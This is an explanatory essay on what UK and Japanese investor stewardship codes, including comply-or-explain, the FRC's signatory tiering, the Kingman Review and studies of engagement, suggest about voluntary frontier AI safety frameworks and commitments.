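# What investor stewardship codes teach about voluntary AI safety commitments

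## How stewardship codes and voluntary AI safety commitments work

A stewardship code is a published set of principles on how large investors should act as part-owners of companies. Pension funds, insurers and fund managers may sign it. Signatories report publicly on their stewardship, which means monitoring the companies they invest in, talking to their managements and voting at their meetings. Britain adopted the first such code in 2010, and Japan followed in 2014. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made voluntary safety commitments. These are public promises about testing their models for dangerous abilities and about the precautions they will take if they find any.

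Investor stewardship codes and voluntary AI safety commitments work in much the same way. An organisation accepts a standard that the law does not require, describes what it does to meet that standard, and leaves outsiders to judge the description. Unlike AI developers, investors have been doing this long enough to leave a record.

### From saver to company

Suppose a nurse pays into a workplace pension. The pension fund is an asset owner, meaning that it holds money for its members, as an insurer does for its policyholders. Its trustees hire an asset manager, a firm that invests the money for a fee, and the manager buys shares in a supermarket chain. The nurse's pension rises or falls with the shares, the manager usually decides how to vote them, and the supermarket's directors decide what to do with the money. Real chains are longer. The one described in *Consultation on a Stewardship Code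 for Institutional Investors* (2010), by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator that writes and runs the British code, also includes custodians who hold the shares through nominee companies, consultants who advise funds on which manager to hire, and specialist firms that cast the votes.

Oversight tends to weaken in a chain like this. If a manager holds 1% of the supermarket and spends a month pressing its board to drop a bad strategy, the manager pays for the whole month, but 99% of any gain goes to other shareholders. Selling the shares or doing nothing is cheaper.

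The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) observed that institutions had come to own most of the shares in quoted companies, so much depended on whether they felt responsible for changing a company when necessary rather than selling their shares. After the 2008 banking crisis, Sir David Walker's 2009 review of bank governance noted that a bank's shareholders have limited liability, whereas the taxpayer had been left with "effectively unlimited liability". On this view, shareholders whose risks fall partly on the public owe the public some supervision of the bank. Walker recommended that the FRC take charge of a stewardship code. The economist John Kay's *UK Equity Markets and Long-term Decision Making* (2012) concluded that short-termism was a problem in British share markets and blamed declining trust and misaligned incentives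 throughout the investment chain.

Goto (2018), in *The Logic and Limits of Stewardship Codes*, argues that the UK code is meant to restrain excessive risk-taking and short-termism for the public's sake, while the Japanese code is meant to make companies focus more on their shareholders' interests. A result that counts as success under the Japanese code might therefore not count as success under the UK code, even though the two texts look alike.

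### Comply or explain

The method behind both codes comes from the Cadbury Committee, which designed it for company boards. The FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up the committee in May 1991, when confidence in company accounts was low. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's businesses then made its work front-page news.

1. The committee wrote a code of best practice. It recommended, for example, a clearly accepted division of responsibilities at the top of a company, so that no one person had unfettered power.
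2. The Stock Exchange would make it a condition of listing that every company state in its annual report whether it complied.
3. A company that departed from the code had to identify each departure and give its reasons.
4. Auditors would review the statement before publication, but only on those points where they could verify compliance objectively.
5. Shareholders would read the statement, then accept the reasons or take the matter up with the board.

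Only the statement was compulsory, and a company that broke the disclosure rule risked public censure from the Exchange. If a company disclosed a departure from the code but gave a weak reason for it, it answered only to its shareholders. The committee said it would rely primarily on "market-based regulation" to put its proposals into effect.

The committee favored a voluntary code over a law because it thought a statute would set a minimum standard, and boards would then be more likely to comply with the letter than the spirit. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code. Voluntary codes in this tradition have usually come with the prospect of legislation. In 2006 the British government took powers to make institutional investors disclose their votes, and said it would use them only if a voluntary regime failed. According to the FRC, two institutions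 published their votes in 2002 and 24 did so by 2008. It is hard to say how much of that rise the threat explains, since the figures give only the end points.

The FRC applied the same method to investors. Under its *UK Stewardship Code* (2012), the second edition, a signatory published a statement describing how it had applied each of seven principles or explaining why it had not. Here too, a binding rule supported the voluntary standard. The financial regulator at the time required most firms that managed money for professional clients to disclose the nature of their commitment to the code or, if they had made none, their alternative investment strategy. Japan's code is likewise not legally binding, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Revision of the Stewardship Code* (2025), and an investor may decline a principle that does not suit it by giving a sufficient reason.

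What counts as a sufficient reason took longer to settle. In December 2011, nearly twenty years after Cadbury, the FRC brought senior investors and company representatives together to compare what each side understood by "explanation", as described in its *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'* (2012). The Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *FRC Publishes Paper on its 'Comply or Explain' Approach to Corporate Governance* (2012) lists the elements of a good explanation that emerged: the background, a rationale specific to the company, whether the departure is temporary, and what the company is doing instead to serve the principle and contain any extra risk.

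### Who reads the explanations

*Comply or explain in corporate governance codes* (Keay, 2014) points out that no British regulator assesses companies' statements. Shareholders and markets must decide whether an explanation is good enough and act if it is not. The design therefore assumes readers who look closely enough to tell a good reason from a bad one and who can penalize a company for a bad one.

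The FRC knew that this reader was often missing. In its 2010 consultation, it said that comply or explain among companies depended on enough investors putting resources into engagement, the dialogue in which an investor tries to influence how a company is run. It introduced the Stewardship Code partly to encourage more investors to do this. But the Stewardship Code also ran on comply or explain, so someone had to read the investors' own statements. The 2012 edition gives this role to asset owners, as the "primary audience" of asset managers' public statements. A pension fund that dislikes a manager's stewardship can hire another manager, and the FRC (2015) hoped that better reports would therefore create a market incentive for engagement. If the fund chooses on fees and returns and doesn't read the statements, a manager loses nothing by writing a poor one. Only the fund's members are left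 to check the fund's choice, and members like the nurse probably won't read stewardship disclosures.

When investors read explanations carelessly, companies write them carelessly. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance with the company code rose, while companies that did not comply frequently fell back on standard explanations. Reading mechanically causes a different problem. If investors and their advisers count every departure against a company, its safest course is to claim full compliance whether or not compliance suits the business. The FRC (2026) acknowledges that this culture has developed and has produced boilerplate that reveals little about how a company runs itself. Both careless and mechanical reading encourage box-ticking, which means satisfying the form of a requirement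 without changing conduct.

Changes in ownership have probably made attentive readers scarcer. Guy Jubb, a former head of stewardship at a large British asset manager, writes in the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity* that UK insurers and pension funds owned 52% of UK listed companies in 1990 and just over 4% in 2020. Large index funds, which buy every company in a market index, have taken much of their place. These funds hold thousands of companies and have few staff to talk to them. They also cannot easily sell their shares in one company in protest, so they have to rely on talking to the company and voting.

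### Apply and explain

Jubb proposes that companies follow "apply and explain", a stricter rule that the FRC has used for investors since 2020. Signatories must apply every principle relevant to their business and describe how they did so, and can no longer decline one. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026* keeps this rule.

Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance, recalls in the FRC's anniversary essay collection *Comply or Explain* (2012) that Dutch and South African codes replaced "comply or explain" with "apply or explain" so that companies could depart from the benchmark without embarrassment. He thought the effectiveness of this softer rule was debatable. South Africa's next code was stricter. Deloitte's *King IV* notes that it assumes organisations apply every principle and requires them to explain how.

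An invented example shows what the stricter rule can and cannot do. Let the principle be: "Signatories make considered use of their votes." One asset manager reports:

> We voted at 412 of 430 company meetings. We missed 18 because our custodian sent the papers late, and we have since changed custodian. We opposed 31 pay policies. At one retailer we wrote to the chair in March, got no answer and voted against the policy in May. It passed with 71% support. The board has not changed it, and we will vote against the committee chair next year.

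Another reports:

> We regard voting as a vital part of stewardship. We consider every resolution carefully, engage constructively with boards where appropriate, and vote in the best long-term interests of our clients.

Both managers have applied and explained. The first reports a failure and a defeat, and makes a promise that a client can check next year. The second says nothing that could prove false, and any other manager could copy its answer into its own report. Comply or explain would have let the second manager say frankly that it seldom votes, and why. Apply and explain removes that option, which raises the standard for willing signatories but gives unwilling ones a reason to write vaguely. The new rule therefore depends on competent readers at least as much as the old one did. Jubb expects apply and explain to reduce box-ticking, and also suggests that auditors give assurance on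 the explanations.

### What AI developers promise

The closest equivalent in AI to a manager's stewardship statement is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In most frameworks, the developer names specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The developer also explains how and when it will test for that ability, which safeguards go with each threshold, who inside the company makes the decision, and how the policy can be changed. Some frameworks also have a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them.

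The core of a developer's safety policy is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. A hypothetical example is "If a model can guide someone without laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen, we will not release it until outside experts have failed to get past its filters and our security could stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing it." To keep the promise, the developer has to test the model at the right time, acknowledge what the tests find, judge honestly whether the safeguards are good enough, and hold the model back if they are not. In the simplest version of such a policy, the developer sets the capability threshold and takes all of these steps itself.

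A developer whose models are still far below the threshold can keep a conditional promise for years without giving anything up. An observer learns almost nothing from those years about what the developer will do when safety means delaying a product. A test that finds no dangerous ability may also have been too weak to detect one.

Pledges to governments differ from the frameworks that companies write for themselves. Typically, a government drafts or negotiates one short text, and several companies accept it, often at a public event. The shared text lets outsiders compare the companies, and no company can rewrite it alone, but it tends to be general because every signatory had to agree to it. A company's own framework can be far more exact about tests and thresholds, but the company can amend it, and two companies may define the same danger in ways that can't be compared. A government that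 believes companies have broken a pledge can legislate, which is the threat the Cadbury Committee relied on. Companies address their own frameworks to customers, staff, investors and the public, and it is less clear what any of them would do about a breach.

In rough order of date, the main codes and commitments are these:

- UK Stewardship Code: 2010, with new editions in 2012, 2020 and 2026
- Japan's Stewardship Code: 2014, with revisions in 2017, 2020 and 2025
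- Pledges by AI companies to the White House: 2023 and 2026
- Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models: 2023
- Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT: 2023
- Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a summit in Seoul: 2024
- Laws that turn published frameworks into a duty, among them California's: 2025

### Four questions

Arguments about whether such commitments "work" often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions: whether organisations signed, whether they reported, whether they acted differently, or whether outcomes changed. People can easily mistake success on one for evidence of success on the next.

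A signature may show very little. From December 2010, every UK-authorised asset manager had to state its commitment to the Stewardship Code or explain why the code did not suit its business, so a long list of signatories partly reflects that rule. The FRC warned that listing a signatory did not mean it endorsed the accuracy of the signatory's statement. Similarly, an AI company can send its chief executive to a signing ceremony and publish nothing afterwards.

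Companies can publish many reports that are inaccurate. The FRC checked a sample of company reports for the 2021 edition of its guidance, *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting*, and found that several companies had departed from the code without acknowledging it, including some that claimed full compliance. Even accurate reports do not show that reporting has changed conduct. The institutions that began to publish their votes between 2002 and 2008 may have kept voting exactly as before.

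Conduct does sometimes change. In 1992 many British companies still had one person as both chairman and chief executive. By 2012 this was highly unusual, according to Baroness Hogg, then chairman of the FRC, who credited the code in her foreword to the FRC's essays. She was not a neutral judge, and Becht attributes the similar spread of independent directors in Europe to peer pressure and the threat of regulation. Still, the change was real, and anyone can check it by reading a list of directors. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether an investor's dialogue with a board was serious or a developer's safety test was thorough.

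Better boardrooms were meant to lead to better outcomes, but good conduct does not guarantee them. Comply or explain had been in place in Britain for fifteen years when the country's banks needed rescuing in 2008, though the banks might have done worse without it. An investor with 1% of the votes can oppose a reckless merger and lose. An AI developer can apply every safeguard it promised and still see harm come from a rival's model, or it can skip them all and, through luck, cause no harm.

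Good conduct among signatories is weak evidence that a stewardship code works until someone compares it with the conduct of investors that did not sign, or with the signatories' own conduct before they signed. A signatory may have been an excellent steward long before it signed, and an investor that never signed may be one too.

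## The first UK Stewardship Code, 2010 to 2018

The first UK Stewardship Code grew out of Walker's diagnosis of the 2008 banking crisis. He concluded that the banks' non-executive directors, who are board members from outside management, had failed in their job of challenging it. He thought closer scrutiny by large shareholders would have helped. These shareholders were to "monitor the monitor", as Davies puts it in *The UK Stewardship Code 2010-2020* (2020). Walker also wanted unhappy shareholders to speak up rather than sell. Directors can ignore a sale, and even if they notice it, they may not learn which decision prompted it.

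Walker had reviewed banks, but the FRC applied his remedy to investors in all listed companies. Davies points out that governance outside the financial sector seems to have held up moderately well in the crisis.

### A code that investors had already written

The FRC agreed to take on the code in December 2009 and published it in July 2010. It could move this fast because it adopted an existing text by the Institutional Shareholders' Committee, which represented the investors who would sign the code. The committee had issued versions of that text since 1991. Davies describes the 2002 version as a maneuver to head off an official code, which worked for a few years.

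The FRC's *Implementation of the UK Stewardship Code* (2010) records 81 responses to its consultation, many of which proposed changes. The FRC thought many of these points valid but put them off to keep up the momentum of the Walker review. Its own additions were small. It asked investors to meet a company's chairman routinely, not only when they were worried, to attend the general meetings of companies in which they had major holdings, and to tell a company when they rejected its reasons for departing from the company code.

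In the FRC's *The UK Stewardship Code* (2010), each of the seven principles is one sentence long. Institutional investors should:

1. publish a policy on how they will carry out their stewardship;
2. have a robust policy on conflicts of interest, and publish it;
3. monitor the companies they invest in;
4. set clear guidelines on when and how they will escalate, meaning put more pressure on a company;
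5. be willing to act together with other investors where appropriate;
6. have a clear policy on voting and on disclosing their votes;
7. report periodically on their stewardship and voting.

An investor could satisfy five of these seven principles by writing something down. Only the third and fifth are directly about how the investor deals with companies and other investors, and the fifth requires only willingness.

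The guidance under the principles was more demanding. If a board did not respond to a private approach, for example, investors were to consider holding extra meetings, going to the chairman, working with other institutions, making a public statement before the annual meeting, putting forward resolutions, or calling a special meeting to replace directors. But the FRC stated that the code was not "a requirement to engage". An investor whose strategy did not include engagement could choose not to engage and explain why.

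The 2012 revision kept the seven principles almost word for word, and the FRC wrote that it "does not change the spirit of the 2010 Code". The changes were mostly in the guidance. Investors now had to identify the firms that advised them on voting and disclose how far they followed the advice. They also had to disclose their approach to lending shares, which matters because whoever borrows a share usually gets its vote. The revision also changed the guidance that managers "should consider" having an outsider check their engagement and voting processes to say that they "should" do so.

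Davies gives a good reason why the resulting statements were so bland. The company code dealt largely with structures, which are easy to check, while the Stewardship Code dealt with behavior that depends on the facts of each case. Nobody can specify in advance when a shareholder with hundreds of holdings should try to unseat a chairman. The FRC couldn't, so it asked investors to publish their own policies, and they couldn't either. Davies quotes the 2018 policy of the large British fund manager M&G, which generally supports managements but promotes changes when companies "consistently fail to meet our reasonable expectations". He finds this sensible, and thinks M&G would probably have had the same information on its website without the code.

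### The FRC grades the signatories

For its first five years, the code ran without any public assessment of what signatories wrote. The FRC's *Developments in Corporate Governance and Stewardship 2015* (2016) reported that there were 302 signatories and that too many of them did not show in their reports that they were following through on their commitments.

The surveys in the same report give a mixed picture. In one, 58% of company representatives had seen more stewardship activity since the code began. In another, 42% of companies saw no difference in the quality of engagement, though half the respondents already thought it good or excellent. More pension funds reported writing stewardship into their contracts with managers (68%, up from 51% a year earlier), but managers reported that fewer of their contracts mentioned it (74%, down from 83%). The FRC suggested that the pension fund and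 manager surveys had sampled different groups. A review of annual reports found more chairmen offering to meet shareholders, but few shareholders accepting. None of these surveys compares signatories with other investors.

In December 2015 the FRC announced plans to grade signatories in two tiers and publish the grades in July 2016. Its staff would assess each statement against the seven principles and the guidance. For the top tier they would look particularly at what the signatory disclosed about conflicts of interest, its evidence of engagement, the resources it gave to stewardship, and how far stewardship was part of its investment process. Before publishing the grades, the FRC would send each signatory its assessment privately and allow time for improvements.

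It published the grades in November 2016, by which time it had added a third tier for asset managers. The FRC's *Tiering of signatories to the Stewardship Code* (2016) defines the tiers as follows:

| Tier | What the FRC found in the statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A good and transparent description of the signatory's approach, with explanations of any alternative approach |
| 2 | Many of the reporting expectations met, but less transparency, or no explanation of departures from the code |
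| 3 (asset managers only) | A generic statement, with poor explanations of departures or none, from a signatory that had not taken part in the process of improving it |

More than 120 of the nearly 300 signatories were in Tier 1, up from about 40 when the exercise began. Tier 1 signatories managed nearly 90% of the assets held by members of the Investment Association, the fund managers' trade body. More than 200 signatories had contacted the FRC to discuss their reporting. The FRC said it would remove Tier 3 asset managers from the list if they did not reach at least Tier 2 within six months.

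Forty asset managers were in Tier 3. The FRC (2017) reported that about 20 improved their statements enough to move up and the rest chose to leave the list. The FRC then abolished the tier. Luke Hildyard of the Pensions and Lifetime Savings Association, which represents pension funds, told the magazine IPE that resignations were always likely because "being a non-signatory sounds better than being classified in the third tier". Each departure raised the average quality of the remaining statements.

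The exercise improved signatories' statements. The number of signatories in Tier 1 tripled within about a year, after the FRC had told signatories privately what was wrong with their statements. It is much less likely that the number of good stewards tripled in that time.

The grades could not settle that question because the FRC assessed signatories' statements. It asked for evidence of engagement but relied on signatories' own accounts for it. Under the published definitions, a manager that seldom spoke to companies but clearly explained why could in principle be placed higher (Tier 1) than one that did excellent work but described it in stock phrases (Tier 3).

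### The Kingman Review

In 2018 two parliamentary committees accused the FRC of timidity and of being too close to the firms it regulated. That April the government asked Sir John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, to review the whole organisation. The business department, BEIS, published his *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018) in December. Kingman recommended replacing the FRC with a new regulator that had proper legal powers.

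Kingman gave the Stewardship Code less than two pages, calling it "a major and well-intentioned intervention" that was "not effective in practice". By then 200 of the 278 signatories were in Tier 1. He attributed the rise in Tier 1 numbers to signatories expanding the policy statements in which they declared their commitment to the principles. He wrote that the FRC was mainly checking the content of these statements, "not actual effectiveness or outcomes".

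In Recommendation 42, Kingman called for a fundamental shift so that a revised code would identify excellent stewardship and focus on its results. He also said the government should consider whether the regulator needed more powers to assess and promote compliance. If the code continued to produce only boilerplate, he wrote, "serious consideration should be given to its abolition".

The verdict had less evidence behind it than its later fame suggests. Davies notes that Kingman did not study empirically whether engagement had increased. Kingman established only that the FRC could not show that it had. Davies still thinks the verdict was probably right, and says that people who knew the field widely shared it. But he objects that outcomes are harder to assess than Kingman implied. Walker had warned shareholders against micromanaging companies in normal times, so an investor could read the code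 and reasonably conclude that a little engagement was best practice. A regulator will find it difficult to mark investors down for doing too little if nobody has said how much engagement is enough.

The FRC (2018) welcomed the recommendations on the day they came out. Its chairman, Sir Win Bischoff, said that Kingman had addressed the gaps in the FRC's powers. In January 2019 the FRC (2019) proposed a new code with "more rigorous public reporting with a focus on outcomes and effectiveness". Martin Webster of the law firm Pinsent Masons called the proposals "the FRC's last throw of the dice for the Code". The new code came into force in 2020.

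### What the manager earns

Several legal scholars had a simpler explanation for weak engagement, one that did not assume bad faith. The Cambridge professors Cheffins and Reddy recall in *The Stewardship Code and Shareholder Engagement* that each had separately predicted the early codes would do little, because of the pattern of share ownership in Britain and the weak incentives of mainstream institutions. In the United States, Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Scott Hirst made a similar argument about institutional investors generally.

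To illustrate the incentive, suppose a fund owns 5% of a company worth £1 billion, a holding of £50 million. The manager charges clients 0.1% a year, or £50,000 on this holding. Now suppose the manager talks the board out of a foolish acquisition and the company's value rises by 1%, or £10 million.

- The company's other shareholders gain £9.5 million.
- The fund's clients gain £500,000.
- The manager gains 0.1% of that £500,000, which is £500 a year.

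If the work cost the manager £5,000 in staff time, the clients would have gained a hundred times that amount. The manager would need ten years to recover its money, assuming the board listened, the gain lasted and the clients stayed. If the chance of success was one in four, the manager could expect £125 a year.

The result depends a lot on the fee. A manager charging 1% would earn an extra £5,000 in the first year and break even. This is one reason to expect more engagement from managers who pick shares than from index funds, which compete on low fees.

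An index fund manager can't make up the difference by attracting new clients with better returns, because every rival that tracks the same index owns the same company and gets the same rise without paying for it. A manager who picks shares has some chance, but the gain in returns is small too. If the £50 million holding is 2% of a £2.5 billion fund, a 1% rise in the company's value adds 0.02% to the fund's return, which no client will notice.

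Actual spending fits the argument. Bonacchi, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Introduction of a Reputation Mechanism for Stewardship Code Voluntary Disclosures*, cite figures that Bebchuk and Hirst compiled for the three largest index fund managers, worldwide, in 2019:

| Manager | Stewardship staff | Stewardship spending | Fee income | Companies held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | 45 | $13.5 million | $9,107 million | 11,246 |
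| Vanguard | 21 | $6.3 million | $3,467 million | 13,225 |
| State Street | 21 | $3.6 million | $2,625 million | 12,291 |

Each of the three spent less than 0.2% of its fee income on stewardship. BlackRock had one stewardship employee for every 250 companies, and Vanguard had one for every 630. The FRC placed all three in Tier 1.

In *The Emperor's New Code?*, Reddy (2021) applies the argument to three kinds of manager. He argues that index funds have almost no incentive to engage with a particular company, since one poor performer does not stop them from tracking the index accurately. Ordinary stock-pickers could gain from engagement, but they will more often sell because their competitors would share the benefit. Activist hedge funds do engage intensively. They look for companies that could be worth more under a different strategy, buy a large stake, and press for the change. They did this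 before the code existed and would do it without one. Reddy concludes that a voluntary code will mostly produce box-ticking or shallow engagement on governance matters from everyone else. He makes an exception for risks that affect a whole portfolio, such as climate change, where an investor can ask many companies for the same thing at little cost.

Davies also argues that an index fund might intervene badly even if it had a reason to intervene, because it doesn't employ analysts to study the strategies of individual companies. He cites a study of the fund manager Aberdeen by Marco Becht and co-authors. When Aberdeen's governance team reported a problem at a company, Aberdeen's staff had more contact with the company's management, but its investment team also tended to sell shares. A manager that is reducing its stake has less to gain from fixing the company.

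The collapse of Carillion, a British construction and services company, in January 2018 shows the same pattern at its worst. Institutions held about a third of the shares. According to Davies, they met the board privately, some voted against its pay policy, and they steadily sold. BlackRock at one point had nearly 9% and apparently raised only pay with the company. The parliamentary inquiry was lenient with the investors because Carillion's board had not given them honest information, and it found that they had "little option other than to divest". That is a fair defense, but it also means that stewardship offered little protection in the kind of case Walker had wanted it for.

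Investors could in principle share the cost of engagement. The Investor Forum, which large institutions fund for this purpose, took up 32 engagements in its first five years. Its members proposed another 25 that it did not take up because too few other members would support them.

The incentive argument is strong, but it applies only to expensive engagement, and its defenders sometimes claim more for it. Voting costs little, and careful voting may pay for itself even at £500 a time for a manager with thousands of holdings. Davies cites evidence that institutions voted against companies' pay proposals in 8% of cases, compared with just over 2% for management proposals in general, which suggests that they gave pay some thought. The argument also leaves out reputation. About 100 of the signatories in 2018, most of them pension funds and other asset owners, had signed although they had no legal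 duty even to declare a position on the code.

One of Cheffins's early predictions did not hold up well either. He expected foreign institutions not to sign the code, since the disclosure rule bound only British ones. In Bonacchi and colleagues' sample, 231 of the 416 signatories with an FRC grade were foreign, though signing does not show what they did afterwards.

### Two statistical studies

Two studies looked for effects of the code on the companies themselves. Lu, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *The UK Stewardship Code and investee earnings quality*, examined companies' accounting. Reported profit includes estimates, such as payments a company expects but has not yet received, and managers can skew these estimates to make profit look better. If investors who follow the code monitor companies better, the companies they own should have more reliable estimates.

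In a sample of large UK companies in 2013, Lu and colleagues found fairly high compliance with the code among investors, but no sign that compliance was associated with more reliable accounts. Stewardship was more likely to be effective when investors had large or long-term shareholdings, whether or not they complied. This fits the incentive argument, since an investor with a large stake that it means to keep gets more of the benefit of its own work. But the study covers an early stage of the code, three years before the FRC published any grades, and engagement might improve things other than the reliability of accounts, such as a company's strategy, that this measure would not capture.

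Bonacchi and colleagues came to a more favorable conclusion about the grading exercise. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, so that anything that affected both groups equally drops out. One group was 245 companies, each with at least one Tier 1 investor, that stayed in the FTSE 350 (the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange) from 2009 to 2018. The other was 964 London-listed companies with no Tier 1 investors. They compared 2014 and 2015, before the grades, with 2017 and 2018.

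They first measured dissent, meaning votes against management on proposals that management supported and ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on voting, opposed. From 2014 to 2018, an average of 9.66% of votes on these proposals went against management at companies with Tier 1 investors, compared with 3.82% at other companies. This gap already existed before 2016, so the grades cannot have caused it. But after 2016, dissent rose more at companies where Tier 1 investors held more of the shares (coefficient 0.015, t-value 2.47). Chance alone would produce so large a result less than one time in fifty.

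Tier 1 investors held 34% of the average FTSE 350 company in the sample. If the study expresses ownership and votes on the same scale, the coefficient implies about half a percentage point more dissent at such a company than at one with no Tier 1 investors. That difference is real, but it would hardly ever change the outcome of a vote.

The researchers also looked at carbon emissions, the share of independent directors and the share of women on the board. All three improved more at the FTSE 350 companies after 2016. The researchers then compared the British companies with 338 companies on the Frankfurt exchange that also had Tier 1 investors. Germany had no stewardship code. The British companies again improved more, although many of the same investors owned shares in both countries. Bonacchi and colleagues infer that Tier 1 investors concentrated their efforts in Britain, where the FRC was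 watching, and they present their findings as a reply to Kingman.

The Frankfurt comparison strengthens the study by making it harder to argue that Tier 1 investors simply happen to care about such things. There are still good reasons to be cautious about the whole result.

In the British study, every FTSE 350 company had a Tier 1 investor, so the comparison group had to come from smaller companies. The researchers reweighted the sample to make the two groups alike in size, debt, profitability and industry, but large companies also face pressures that small ones don't. In 2016, for example, the same year the grades started, the government-backed Hampton-Alexander Review began pressing FTSE 350 companies to fill a third of their board seats with women by 2020. The Frankfurt comparison doesn't remove this problem, because the review's target didn't apply to German companies.

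The voting data have a different weakness. They give only the total vote against management at each company, not how each investor voted, so some of the extra dissent may have come from shareholders with no grade. The study also compares Tier 1 signatories only with investors that had never signed. It leaves out investors in Tiers 2 and 3 because they held so few shares, on average 2.42% and 1.42% of a company. Even if the results are right, they don't show that the FRC had correctly told good signatories from poor ones, which was the purpose of the tiers.

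However, the £500 calculation omits fees from new clients, and Bonacchi and colleagues think managers wanted the top grade because it helped them win business. They report that the pension provider Scottish Widows, with more than £190 billion under management, now invests only with signatories of the code. This part of their evidence is anecdotal. At a fee of 0.1%, though, a contract to manage £1 billion brings in £1 million a year, or 2,000 times what the manager in the example earned by improving the company. A manager who could lose a contract like that has a strong reason to remain a signatory, and between 2016 and 2018 it could do so by sending the FRC a well-written statement.

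## The UK codes of 2020 and 2026

Kingman had complained that the FRC was mainly checking what investors wrote about their policies. The 2020 code required investors to report on what they had done. Investors had become signatories to the first code by publishing a statement, but to sign the new one, they had to send the FRC a report on the past year that it judged good enough.

The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code Consultation* (2024) reviews how the 2020 code worked. The code had twelve principles for asset owners and managers, up from seven, and a separate six for service providers, such as the consultants who advise pension funds. All were on an apply-and-explain basis, and signatories reported under three headings: context, activity and outcome. On engagement, for example, a manager might explain how it chooses which companies to talk to (context), describe five meetings with a water company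 about leaking pipes (activity), and say whether the company had agreed to replace the pipes (outcome). The FRC's list of what it expected to read for three of the principles ran to two pages.

The FRC also widened the meaning of stewardship. Signatories now had to cover bonds, property and other assets as well as shares, and the definition referred to long-term value for clients "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". As Cheffins and Reddy point out, most of the twelve principles were not about engagement with companies. Four dealt with talking to companies, joining with other investors, escalating, and using votes and other rights. The rest dealt with matters such as the investor's own governance, conflicts of interest and response to market-wide risks.

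Cheffins and Reddy attribute the expansion partly to politics. Theresa May, who became prime minister in 2016, wanted business to take more responsibility for its effects on society. When her party lost its majority in 2017, she could no longer count on passing laws to achieve this, and the FRC took on much of the agenda.

### A third of applicants fail

The FRC (2021) published its first list in September 2021. It had accepted 125 of 189 applicants and refused 64. Asset managers did worst:

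| Type of applicant | Applied | Accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset managers | 147 | 90 | 61% |
| Asset owners | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Service providers | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| All | 189 | 125 | 66% |

Unsuccessful applicants had commonly skipped some of the principles or relied on policy statements where the FRC wanted evidence. According to Kingman, signatories had reached the top tier of the first code by expanding such statements.

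The first list included BlackRock and Vanguard but not State Street or Schroders, a large British manager. The FRC named only successful applicants, so the list does not show whether State Street and Schroders had applied. Both had joined by January 2026.

The FRC gave each failed applicant individual feedback and let it apply again, and many did. In the second round, the FRC (2022) accepted 74 of 105 applications, which brought the total to 199 signatories. By January 2026, there were 291 signatories with £57.3 trillion under management, according to the FRC's *Latest signatories announced ahead of transition to UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2026). This was slightly more signatories than the earlier, easier code had.

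The FRC had shown that it would reject applicants, but it still judged them by their reports. An applicant that failed in 2021 and passed in 2022 had certainly written a better report. It may also have become a better steward, since a firm with no engagement to describe must either do some or invent it, but the FRC had no way to observe the engagement itself.

### What signatories say has changed

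The FRC commissioned research on whether the new code was changing practice. Tilba, Wilson and colleagues surveyed and interviewed investors between May and September 2021 for *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on practice and reporting*. IPE reports that they surveyed 51 asset managers and four asset owners. They interviewed 18 managers and nine owners.

Of the managers, 61% said the code had made the quality of engagement between investors and companies moderately better, and 16% said very much better. The other 24% saw no change. Nearly all the managers had added stewardship staff in the past one to two years, 43% of them significantly. About three-quarters had increased their research budgets.

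These findings all rely on what investors said about themselves. Every participant had applied to become a signatory and was waiting for the FRC's decision, so the study left out investors that had looked at the code and decided against it. The researchers kept the answers anonymous, and Claudia Chapman, the FRC's head of stewardship, told IPE she hoped this would make people more candid than they are in public reports. Anonymity probably did help, but it does not make managers good judges of their own meetings.

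Some of the answers are more reliable than others. A firm knows whether it has hired three people, and its colleagues and clients can see them, but whether its conversations with companies have improved is a matter of opinion. The researchers found that most managers thought the Code had improved the quality of engagement. The FRC's chief executive, Sir Jon Thompson, went further than this evidence in his foreword to the research, where he stated as fact that the quality of engagement "has improved under the influence of the Code".

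Even the hiring may be due less to the code than it seems. Clients had become much more interested in climate change, and new rules required certain pension schemes to report on how they had carried out their stewardship policies, so a manager adding staff in 2021 had several reasons to do so. Managers were asked in the survey what the code had contributed, but they could only guess how many people they would have hired without it.

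In interviews, 12 of the 18 managers and eight of the nine owners said that the code gave them a useful framework for reporting and gave stewardship teams more leverage inside their organisations. One head of stewardship described telling colleagues that "there's a regulation now telling us we should do this", although the code was voluntary.

Asset owners had also changed how they dealt with managers. Those that had signed the 2012 code said they used to ask managers for their policies but seldom challenged how managers applied them. Now they asked what particular engagements had achieved. One large manager said that everyone who had invited it to bid for business in the previous year had asked whether it was a signatory. This is the most encouraging finding in the study, because the code's design depends on clients asking such questions.

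Other interviewees were less impressed. One investment head at a small manager said, "We've not really changed anything", apart from becoming more sophisticated about predicting which companies would meet their goals. Although 89% of managers had their own voting policies, interviewees believed that votes matched the recommendations of outside advisers nine times out of ten. That does not suggest much independent judgment, though it is compatible with careful thought, since an adviser may be right or may be applying the client's own policy.

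Seven managers and one owner said that the extra activity had made it harder to get meetings with companies, because so many investors now wanted them. Some smaller managers found themselves talking to "green gatekeepers", company staff or advisers with little authority. But seven managers said that the code had made access easier.

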